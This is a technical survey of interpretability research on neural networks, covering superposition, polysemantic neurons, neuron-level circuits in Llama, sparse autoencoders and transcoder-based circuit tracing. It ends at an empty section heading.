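The hidden layer in these networks has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues gave the layer one by adding a ReLU, and features began to line up with neurons. In a network with ten features and five neurons, every neuron represented a single feature if features were present at least half the time. With rarer features, some neurons represented one feature and others several. When features were present 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Whether a neuron is a good unit of analysis can therefore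 depend on the statistics of the data, and can differ between neurons in the same layer.

### What later theory changed

Later work explained more precisely when sharing helps. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) calls the same fractional share "capacity" and shows that the shares cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. In its simplified model, as Shi and colleagues explain, sharing can be optimal only if a feature's kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. For example, a feature that is 1 or −1 with probability p/2 each, and 0 otherwise, has a kurtosis of 1/p, which exceeds 3 when the feature is nonzero less than a third of the time. Below the threshold, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. The threshold depends on this model's loss, so it may not apply to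 other models.

A network can drop some features even when all are equally important. Assuming equal importance, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes a partial phase, in which a network shares dimensions but drops some features, from a full phase, in which it represents all of them.

The toy models mostly used features that occurred independently, which makes interference a kind of noise. Prieto and colleagues found that interference can help when features tend to occur together, as many words do. They trained a similar network to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. "December" adds to the network's reading for "Christmas", which usually helps when both words are present. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages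 that contained it.

These correlations made related words form clusters and the months form a circle, as researchers have also seen in language models. The toy models of 2022 included some correlated features but did not explain these patterns. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, even though none of their directions were orthogonal. In the earlier example, where the features were independent, the R² was 1/2.

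Having very few dimensions favours codes that exploit correlations, and so does weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. These codes need squared weights that total about m, while filtering out interference with a ReLU requires about d. Both kinds of code can exist in the same network. In a network with 800 dimensions, 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder, while the 522 most frequent words did not.

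### Incidental polysemanticity

Neurons can become polysemantic even when a layer has plenty of them. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) traces this to the network's random initial weights. By chance, each feature matches one neuron slightly better than the rest. If training favours sparse activity, that neuron tends to end up representing the feature. Two unrelated features sometimes start with the same best-matching neuron, and training can strengthen the overlap instead of removing it.

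With m neurons, any two features have a 1 in m chance of starting on the same one. For example, 256 features form 32,640 pairs, so in a layer of 4,096 neurons about eight pairs would start on the same neuron, even though there are 16 neurons for every feature. Two features can keep sharing a neuron if they push it in opposite directions, because a ReLU can then separate them. This is easy in the toy model because two features are never active at once. Features that often occur together would probably not stay on the same neuron.

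Such a pair can satisfy both of Prieto and colleagues' conditions, but it arises by accident during training rather than from a shortage of dimensions. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much rotation, chance and a shortage of dimensions each contribute to polysemantic neurons in real networks. The answer affects how many parts a researcher should look for, because a rotated layer of m neurons has at most m feature directions, while a layer that is short of dimensions may have many more.

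### Computing with shared neurons

To store a feature, a layer only has to keep its value recoverable, but networks also have to compute new features, such as whether a text is both in French and about a dog. To test whether one neuron can contribute to several calculations, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. An absolute value is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which normally takes two neurons, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When features were rare enough, the network approximated the absolute values of many more, and every neuron contributed to several of them.

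Researchers traced one of the tricks involved, in which a neuron serves two features, A and B. A enters the neuron with weight 2 and leaves with weight 1/2, while B enters with weight −1/2 and leaves with weight 2. If B is −1, the neuron's activity is 1/2, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and only 1/4 to A's. If A is 1, the activity is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but an incorrect 4 to B's. The neuron's role makes sense only together with that of a second neuron, which subtracts a large amount from B's output whenever A is positive. A final ReLU then turns the negative result into zero.

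Computing with features requires far more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider networks that compute N outputs, each indicating whether a particular pair of features is present. They prove that the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as √(N log N) and construct a network that needs only about √N · log N neurons.

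The lower bound comes from counting. The N outputs can come in N! different orders, so a design whose weights can be set to produce any of these orders needs roughly N log N bits of weights. A layer of m neurons has about m² weights. If each weight holds a few bits and the number of layers is fixed, m² must be at least on the order of N log N. For a million outputs, leaving out constant factors, the layer needs about 4,500 neurons. Storing a million features, with only a few active at a time, takes a number of dimensions proportional to log N, which is about 20. So m neurons can store a number of features that is exponential in m but can compute only about m²/log m.

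This limit applies to a design that must handle any task in the family, and a particular task may need fewer neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes whether each possible pair of features is present. Each neuron connects to a random set of features and becomes active if at least two of them are present. Averaging the activations of the neurons that connect to both French and dogs shows whether both features are present. Other features sometimes activate these neurons too, but if few features are present, the average stays close to the right answer. The construction is less promising in practice because, for a million features, the formula for the number of neurons contains a factor of about 25 billion, even in the version where each input feature has its own dimension.

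Hänni and colleagues also show that suitable networks with random weights make all such pairs readable. So if a researcher can decode "French and dogs" from a layer, that may not be a result of training.

### The dispute over compressed computation

Researchers still disagree about whether ordinary training produces computation in superposition. In a standard example from 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 rare features. The obvious strategy is to compute 50 of them perfectly and ignore the rest, which gives an average loss of 0.0833 per feature. Their network had a lower loss, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

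Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The original network carried its 100 features along random directions in a residual stream. These directions were only nearly orthogonal, so each output picked up small amounts of other features. Training this network is mathematically equivalent to training a simpler one to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the inputs. The network could lower its loss by fitting the Mx term, without computing any extra ReLUs.

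The advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues removed M, and also when they took a network trained with M and continued training it without M. Making M larger increased the advantage, up to a point. They could not fully explain how the network works, since the weights they built by hand from M beat the obvious strategy but not the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the results come from single training runs.

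The absolute-value experiment may have a related problem, because its hidden layer was narrower than its input. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of networks that detect pairs of features, argues that this narrowness makes it hard to distinguish computation in superposition from compressed computation.

A small change to the training produced a more convincing example. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual stream and penalised the fourth power of each error instead of its square. This makes the penalty for ignoring a feature completely larger relative to the penalty for computing several features imperfectly. For example, errors of 1 on one feature and 0 on another add up to about the same as errors of 0.7 on both when squared (1 against 0.98), but to about twice as much when raised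 to the fourth power (1 against 0.48). Their network computed only half the features when trained on squared errors, but computed all 100 about equally well when trained on fourth powers, with a loss 28 times lower than that of the obvious strategy.

Each feature in this network uses five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves ten to twelve features. To test whether the set of active neurons identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons. The strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. Hand-designed sets of neurons with small overlaps performed almost as well as the network's own, so the exact sets matter little. The network's outputs are systematically too small, which limits how much each active feature leaks into the outputs of absent ones.

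This example is a single layer with an artificial task and an unusual loss. In a deeper network, small errors could build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues' design alternates layers that compute with layers that correct errors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reports that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim disturbed the activations of large language models and found signs that the models correct errors in specific features.

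## Individual neurons as parts

Neurons are the natural first candidate for a network's parts because the architecture already separates them. The nonlinearity makes the neuron axes a privileged basis, so features are more likely to align with single neurons, but Elhage and colleagues showed with toy models that this alignment is not guaranteed.

### Before and after the output matrix

The MLP's output has no such basis, because the matrix W₂ mixes the neurons together on the way to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, an active neuron adds one column of W₂, multiplied by its activation, to the 4,096-dimensional stream. Practically all of that column's entries are nonzero, so a researcher would count thousands of parts by listing the output's coordinates but only one by listing active neurons.

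Llama and most other recent language models use gated MLPs. Each neuron in a gated MLP computes two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and its activation is σ(g)·u, where σ is a smooth variant of the ReLU. A strongly active neuron therefore has an activation of about g·u, which can be positive or negative. If g is 3, the activation is about 6 when u is 2 and about −6 when u is −2. Since g·u = [(g + u)² − (g − u)²]/4, the activation is strongly positive for inputs along the sum of the neuron's two weight vectors and strongly negative for inputs along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, note that these two directions are nearly orthogonal, and they count each neuron as two parts, one for each sign.

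### Selective neurons

Some of the first large-scale evidence about single neurons came from image recognition. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) marked the regions of each image where a unit was most active and compared them with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as lamps, dogs or stripes. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the two regions' combined area, a lenient standard. Many units matched a concept, but far fewer concepts had a matching unit after the layer's axes were rotated at random, even though a rotation loses no information. The matches therefore depended on the trained network's own axes.

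A neuron that matches a concept may still matter little to the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured how selective neurons were for particular classes of image in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. Their index is (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the neuron's average activity for the class that activates it most and b is its average for all the others. A neuron with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8. They then ablated neurons and found little or no relation between a neuron's selectivity and the loss of accuracy, so a recognisable "cat neuron" was not generally more important than a neuron that nobody could interpret.

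However, overall accuracy can hide damage to individual classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, losing all accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found that removing single units could badly reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Selectivity is therefore a poor guide to a neuron's general importance, but selective neurons may still be important for specific tasks.

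Researchers often label a neuron in a language model by reading the sentences that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can mislead. The study collected the top sentences for neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, from several bodies of text. A neuron's top sentences from one source often shared an obvious theme, but those from another source shared a different one. Each source covers a limited range of English, so its top sentences can resemble one another in ways that do not hold elsewhere. The same thing happened with directions that combined several neurons, so the illusion is not specific to individual neurons.

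A neuron can also look simpler than it is if we examine only the examples that activate it most strongly. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B with the latents of transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to reproduce a layer's computation. Their automated test measured how easily the examples for one neuron or latent can be told apart from the examples for others. The neurons scored about as well as the latents on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from their whole range of activity.

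Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked for neurons that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The neurons they selected distinguished texts with the phrase from texts without it with an average score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But in the text that activated each selected neuron most, the neuron was responding to the target phrase in almost no cases, compared with 75.6% of cases for transcoder latents.

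### Sparse circuits in Llama

Another approach is to find out which neurons a behaviour depends on, regardless of what they seem to mean. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The prompts were incomplete sentences such as "The parents", which needs "are" and not "is", and "The secretaries near the cars", where a second noun comes between the subject and the verb. The researchers measured the logit difference between the correct verb and its wrong-number form. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of prompts to choose a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

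They gave each neuron a score for its influence on the logit difference, kept the highest-scoring neurons and fixed the rest at their average activations. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m(C) is the average logit difference with only the circuit intact, m(M) is that of the whole model, and m(∅) is that with every candidate neuron ablated. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and the other neurons intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the whole model scores 5 and the fully ablated one scores 1. A circuit that scores 4.8 by itself has a faithfulness of 0.95, and if the model scores 1.2 without it, its completeness is 0.05. This sense of faithfulness is narrower than the usual one, because a circuit could reproduce the model's logit difference through a different computation.

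Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference. Earlier comparisons that favoured learned directions over neurons had used the output coordinates to represent neurons, which made neurons look much worse.

The size of a circuit also depends on the method used to score neurons. A common method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on a contrasting prompt to its value on the original prompt. It averages the gradient (how fast the logit difference changes as the activation changes) over these steps and multiplies the average by the total change in activation. This took ten backward passes, and the estimates can be noisy in deep models.

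Arora and colleagues got better results from RelP, which needs one backward pass. It treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a fixed number, chosen to match the nonlinearity's output on the current input, so that influence passes through the network almost linearly. The gated MLPs need a correction because they multiply two quantities. If g is 3 and u is 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each quantity by its gradient gives 3 × 2 for g and 2 × 3 for u, a total of 12, which is twice the product. RelP corrects this by halving the gradient at each such multiplication. The researchers used these simplifications only to choose neurons and tested the circuits in the original model.

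With RelP, circuits of about 200 of Llama's 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers) were almost perfectly faithful and complete. They were about as small and faithful as circuits built from sparse autoencoders, and neuron circuits also performed well in two Gemma models.

The connections were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections on each prompt, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. A person could read through a list of 200 neurons, but not 100,000 connections.

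### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues also studied a task with an intermediate step. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. In the version of Llama that Meta trained to follow instructions, their method selected 257 neurons. The researchers sorted 23 that had meaningful automatically generated descriptions into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had used learned directions to find the same groups in a different model.

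To test the groups, the researchers multiplied their activations by a constant. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the change fitted the group's supposed role. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. They then varied a single "say a capital" neuron across 50 such questions and could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. This is good evidence that the model uses an internal step from state to capital to reach the answer, and that one neuron can strongly affect this process.

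The evidence for the neurons' labels is weaker than the evidence for their effects. A person chose the 23 neurons in the diagram partly because their descriptions fitted the expected steps, and the diagram omits 234 others. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un".

Other circuits in the same study contain clearer cases of neurons with several meanings. In the agreement circuit, one neuron has positive activations at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative activations on plural verbs and nouns in other languages. When the model adds two numbers, another neuron's negative activations influence the answer in almost exactly the cases where the sum ends in 7. This neuron's automatically generated description is about years, such as 2017 and 1797, in texts about American presidents.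 Perhaps both uses involve a final 7, but nobody could have predicted the neuron's role in addition from the description.

So the study shows that a small set of neurons can control a behaviour, but not that each neuron has one meaning. A circuit for one task covers only that task's inputs, and only one of a polysemantic neuron's meanings may be relevant to those inputs.

### Groups of neurons and redundancy

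If several neurons do the same job, measuring one neuron's selectivity or the effect of removing it won't reveal its role. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for groups of neurons. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer, and used a clustering algorithm to group neurons that appeared together unusually often.

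One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel sound after "an". The table shows the effect of removing different sets of MLP neurons from those six layers. The effect is measured by KL divergence, which is how far the model's predicted probabilities move, with 0 meaning no change. Four neurons that are influential on a large share of all prompts stayed active throughout.

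| Neurons removed | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six in the group | 4.99 |
| All 86,016 except the six and the four | 0.053 |
| All 86,016 except the four | 3.15 |

The six neurons are partly interchangeable. Keeping only the strongest gave an average divergence of 0.68, compared with 4.56 for keeping none of the six. But removing any one neuron from the full group, even the strongest, had almost no effect, so a researcher who ablated them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. By contrast, removing one neuron from a group that copies names from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

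Shilov and colleagues found thousands of groups of neurons with functions such as closing brackets, completing set phrases and multiplying numbers. On 10.3% of new prompts, some group of at most 128 neurons was both necessary and sufficient for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. For the other prompts, the model may rely on larger or more diffuse sets of neurons, or the method may have missed the relevant groups. For example, it analyses only the last token of each prompt, so it misses groups that work across several tokens. On this evidence, neurons are good parts for some behaviours, but the number of such behaviours is still unknown.

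### Training networks with readable neurons

Researchers can also try to train networks in ways that make neurons better parts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has just a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

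They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it with every other node fixed at its average. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the stream. At the same task performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary, dense model with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task.

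One circuit decides whether a string that opened with a single or double quotation mark should close with a single or double one. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes active on either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
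3. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

This comes close to a full account of a mechanism in Machamer and colleagues' sense, because it includes what each part does as well as how the parts connect. However, it covers only one task. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) addresses this limitation by testing whether individual weights can be understood across all of the training data.

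A second circuit passed a harder test, in which researchers used it to predict mistakes they had not yet seen. The model must close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. A long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model omit the second bracket, while a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should make it add one too many. The full model made both mistakes.

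Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are built for dense matrices. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones. Even in sparse models, the circuits for harder tasks include nodes that serve several purposes.

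The researchers also tried to use sparse models to understand dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with small networks that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. This is an early result from a four-layer model.

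### Whether pruned circuits are the network's own

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the full network uses. In February 2026, a researcher who repeated the experiments on simple English stories confirmed that sparse models usually give smaller circuits, but found several signs that the circuits were unfaithful to the full network.

The first came from a nonsense task. The researcher searched for a circuit that would predict "is" for a man's name and "when" for a woman's name, in sentences where the correct word was "he" or "she". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task took about 10 nodes, so the search finds real behaviour more easily, but it can also assemble a circuit for a behaviour the model does not have.

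Some nodes also changed their role once the rest of the network was removed. One was positive for men's names in the full model but negative for women's names in the circuit. An attention head that focused on the name in the full model spread its attention evenly in the circuit, but it still worked because the remaining nodes carried almost no signal from any other word.

The clearest failure involved sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him" because it refers to Leo. The search used only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first person named or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. But many of the 77 successful searches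 found circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

One reason a search can go wrong is that it removes thousands of nodes at once and can choose nodes whose effects cancel. If one node adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, and the circuit appears complete without them. Removing random subsets of these nodes would reveal the error, because some subsets would contain only one of the two. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing nodes at their averages is a weaker test than replacing them with values from other inputs, and that their circuits do not fully pass the stricter kind of test.

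The criticism applies to the search for circuits, not to sparse training itself. It may also be too harsh on the original circuits, because the replication zeroed the removed nodes instead of setting them to averages, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. Arora and colleagues rank neurons by their influence in the intact model instead of searching for the best-performing combination, so their circuits are probably less exposed to the problem. But they also fix all the other neurons at once, and a high faithfulness score alone cannot rule out that some of those neurons cancel each other out.

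## Directions learned by sparse dictionaries

Arora and colleagues' circuits in Llama are small, but some neurons in them respond to several unrelated things. If a network stores features in superposition, each feature has its own direction, but researchers don't know those directions in advance. They search for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each of the model's activation vectors by adding together a few entries. Each entry, called a latent, has a fixed direction and an activity that changes with the input.

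### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation vector x into one activity for each latent, and the decoder turns these activities back into an approximation of x:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here eᵢ is the list of weights that latent i applies to x, dᵢ is the latent's direction, and bᵢ and c are adjustable constants. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained the encoder and decoder together to minimize the average of

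|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ|dᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. The factor |dᵢ| prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions. Training requires only recordings of the model's activations on a large amount of text, without labels, and does not change the model.

For example, suppose an SAE has learned the three directions from earlier for French, dogs and chess: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Let the encoder use the same three vectors, with each bᵢ equal to −0.2, c equal to zero and λ equal to 0.4. If the activation vector is (2, 0), the SAE processes it as follows:

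1. The dot products with the three vectors are 2, −1 and −1.
2. Adding −0.2 gives 1.8, −1.2 and −1.2, and the ReLU leaves activities of 1.8, 0 and 0.
3. The decoder returns 1.8 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 0).
4. The squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, so the loss is 0.76.

Activities of 3, 1 and 1 would rebuild (2, 0) exactly, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. But the penalty would then be 2, so training favours a single active latent. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate that latent's activity, because raising it to 2 would remove the error but increase the loss to 0.8.

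*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) defines two common SAE variants whose training does not reward shrinking the activities. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activities and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE sets activities below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged, and its penalty depends only on how many latents are active.

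### From one layer to a production model

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable latents from a one-layer transformer. By Anthropic's account, it decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. At the time, it was unclear whether the method would work on large models.

Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model at the time. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Other latents respond to abstract concepts such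 as sarcasm or errors in code, often in several languages. The researchers could also steer the model by changing the activities of latents, with effects that matched the latents' labels.

About 65% of the largest dictionary's latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use. The paper also warns against reading too much into a latent's label. A latent for deception shows only that the model represents deception, which it would need to do just to understand a story about a liar.

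An SAE describes what a layer represents at one point in the network, but not how the model computes one latent from others.

### Transcoders

The effect of one SAE latent on another is hard to trace through an MLP. A latent's direction usually mixes many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection changes with the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent on one input. We cannot infer from that one input whether Polish surnames always activate the later latent, or whether English surnames would also activate it.

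Their solution was the transcoder, which has the same formulas as an SAE but a different target. It takes the MLP's input x and learns to produce the MLP's output, so the error term becomes |MLP(x) − x̂|². The transcoder can then stand in for the MLP. Its latents write directly to the residual stream, where later latents read from it, so the direct contribution of latent i to a later latent j is

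fᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ).

Suppose dᵢ is (0.6, 0.8) and eⱼ is (0.5, 0.5). Their dot product is 0.7, so an activity of 3 contributes 2.1. The activity varies with the input, but the dot product is fixed, and researchers can calculate it from the weights alone. They can calculate which tokens would activate a latent in the same way, without running the model on any text. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of Polish and other European surnames.

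This extra information did not make the latents harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. Researchers still use transcoders of this kind, one per layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses transcoders with 163,840 latents each.

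*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, with a separate direction for each. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over the latents of layer ℓ and all earlier layers. If seven MLPs in a row strengthen the same signal, per-layer transcoders need a chain of seven latents to describe this, while a cross-layer transcoder may need only one.

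### Tracing a circuit

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million latents. The new model's top prediction matched the original's on about half of a set of prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This was not accurate enough to study directly, because small errors build up from layer to layer. To explain the model's output on a particular prompt, they therefore corrected the replacement:

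1. They ran the original model on the prompt and recorded its activations.
2. At each layer and token, they added an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's reconstruction. They also fixed the attention proportions at their recorded values, along with the factors that the model uses to rescale its activations.
3. They drew a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the output logits. The strength of each connection is the source's activity multiplied by a weight, and the connections into a latent add up to its input before the nonlinearity.
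4. They removed the nodes and connections with little influence on the output. This typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.

The corrected replacement exactly matches the original model's output on that prompt, but only because the error terms make up any difference. A graph is therefore a hypothesis that researchers have to test by intervening on the original model.

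*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses a dictionary of 30 million latents to graph how latents activate one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate others that promote saying a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together activate latents that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

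The researchers sorted the latents into groups by hand before testing them. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the activity of the Texas group fell, the "say a capital" group barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the Texas latents in the Dallas prompt and activated the California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Dallas was still in the prompt, so a memorized link between Dallas and Austin cannot be the whole explanation.

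These interventions are fairly crude, because researchers suppress a group by setting its activities to a negative multiple of their usual values, which is a larger change than removing the group. Lindsey and colleagues chose examples that had worked, and report that the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Arora and colleagues found the same groups using neurons, so the Dallas result does not by itself favour learned directions over neurons.

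A second example, 36 + 59, shows how far the graphs can predict the effects of interventions. Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the rough size of the sum along one path and works out its last digit along another. Suppressing the latents for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91. The researchers also mislabelled some latents when they had only examples of ordinary text. They thought one latent detected a sum ending in 5 when it actually detected a 6 and a 9, and they corrected the label by checking every sum of two numbers below 100. Most latents can't be checked this completely.

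### What the graphs leave out

The error terms contain whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They influence later nodes, but the graph does not show where they come from. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model left an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku left 21.7%. The errors can also be concentrated in the part of a prompt that matters most for explaining the model's behavior. In one case, the model refused a request for malware that was typed in scrambled capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

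Ameisen and colleagues measured these gaps in two ways. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from tokens and latents rather than error terms, with influential nodes counted more heavily. The replacement score is a stricter measure, the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. The table compares dictionaries with 10 million latents in total.

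| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The two kinds of transcoder explain almost the same share of each step, so most of the difference in replacement scores probably comes from the number of steps. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, 2.3 steps keep 0.8^2.3, or about 60%. At 78% per step, 3.7 steps keep about 40%. This calculation treats all steps alike, but it comes close to both scores.

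The shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not match the model's own computation. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer graph contained a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark latents that strengthened one another, which the cross-layer graph did not show. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logical network whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same results. A blog post on the same work attributes the problem to common sparsity penalties, which can reward this kind of replacement, and reports early signs that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply very different circuits in real language models.

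Ameisen and colleagues changed a latent's activity and compared the effects in the replacement model with those in the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, and the discrepancies grew with each layer. The graphs therefore show a latent's immediate effects more reliably than its distant ones.

Because the graphs hold the attention proportions fixed, they also don't explain why the model attended to a particular word, which is often the interesting part. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction without showing why the model attended to it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention to the graphs. The graphs also omit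 inactive latents by default, although a behaviour sometimes depends on one latent keeping another inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, recognising a familiar name suppresses latents for "can't answer".

### The structure of the errors

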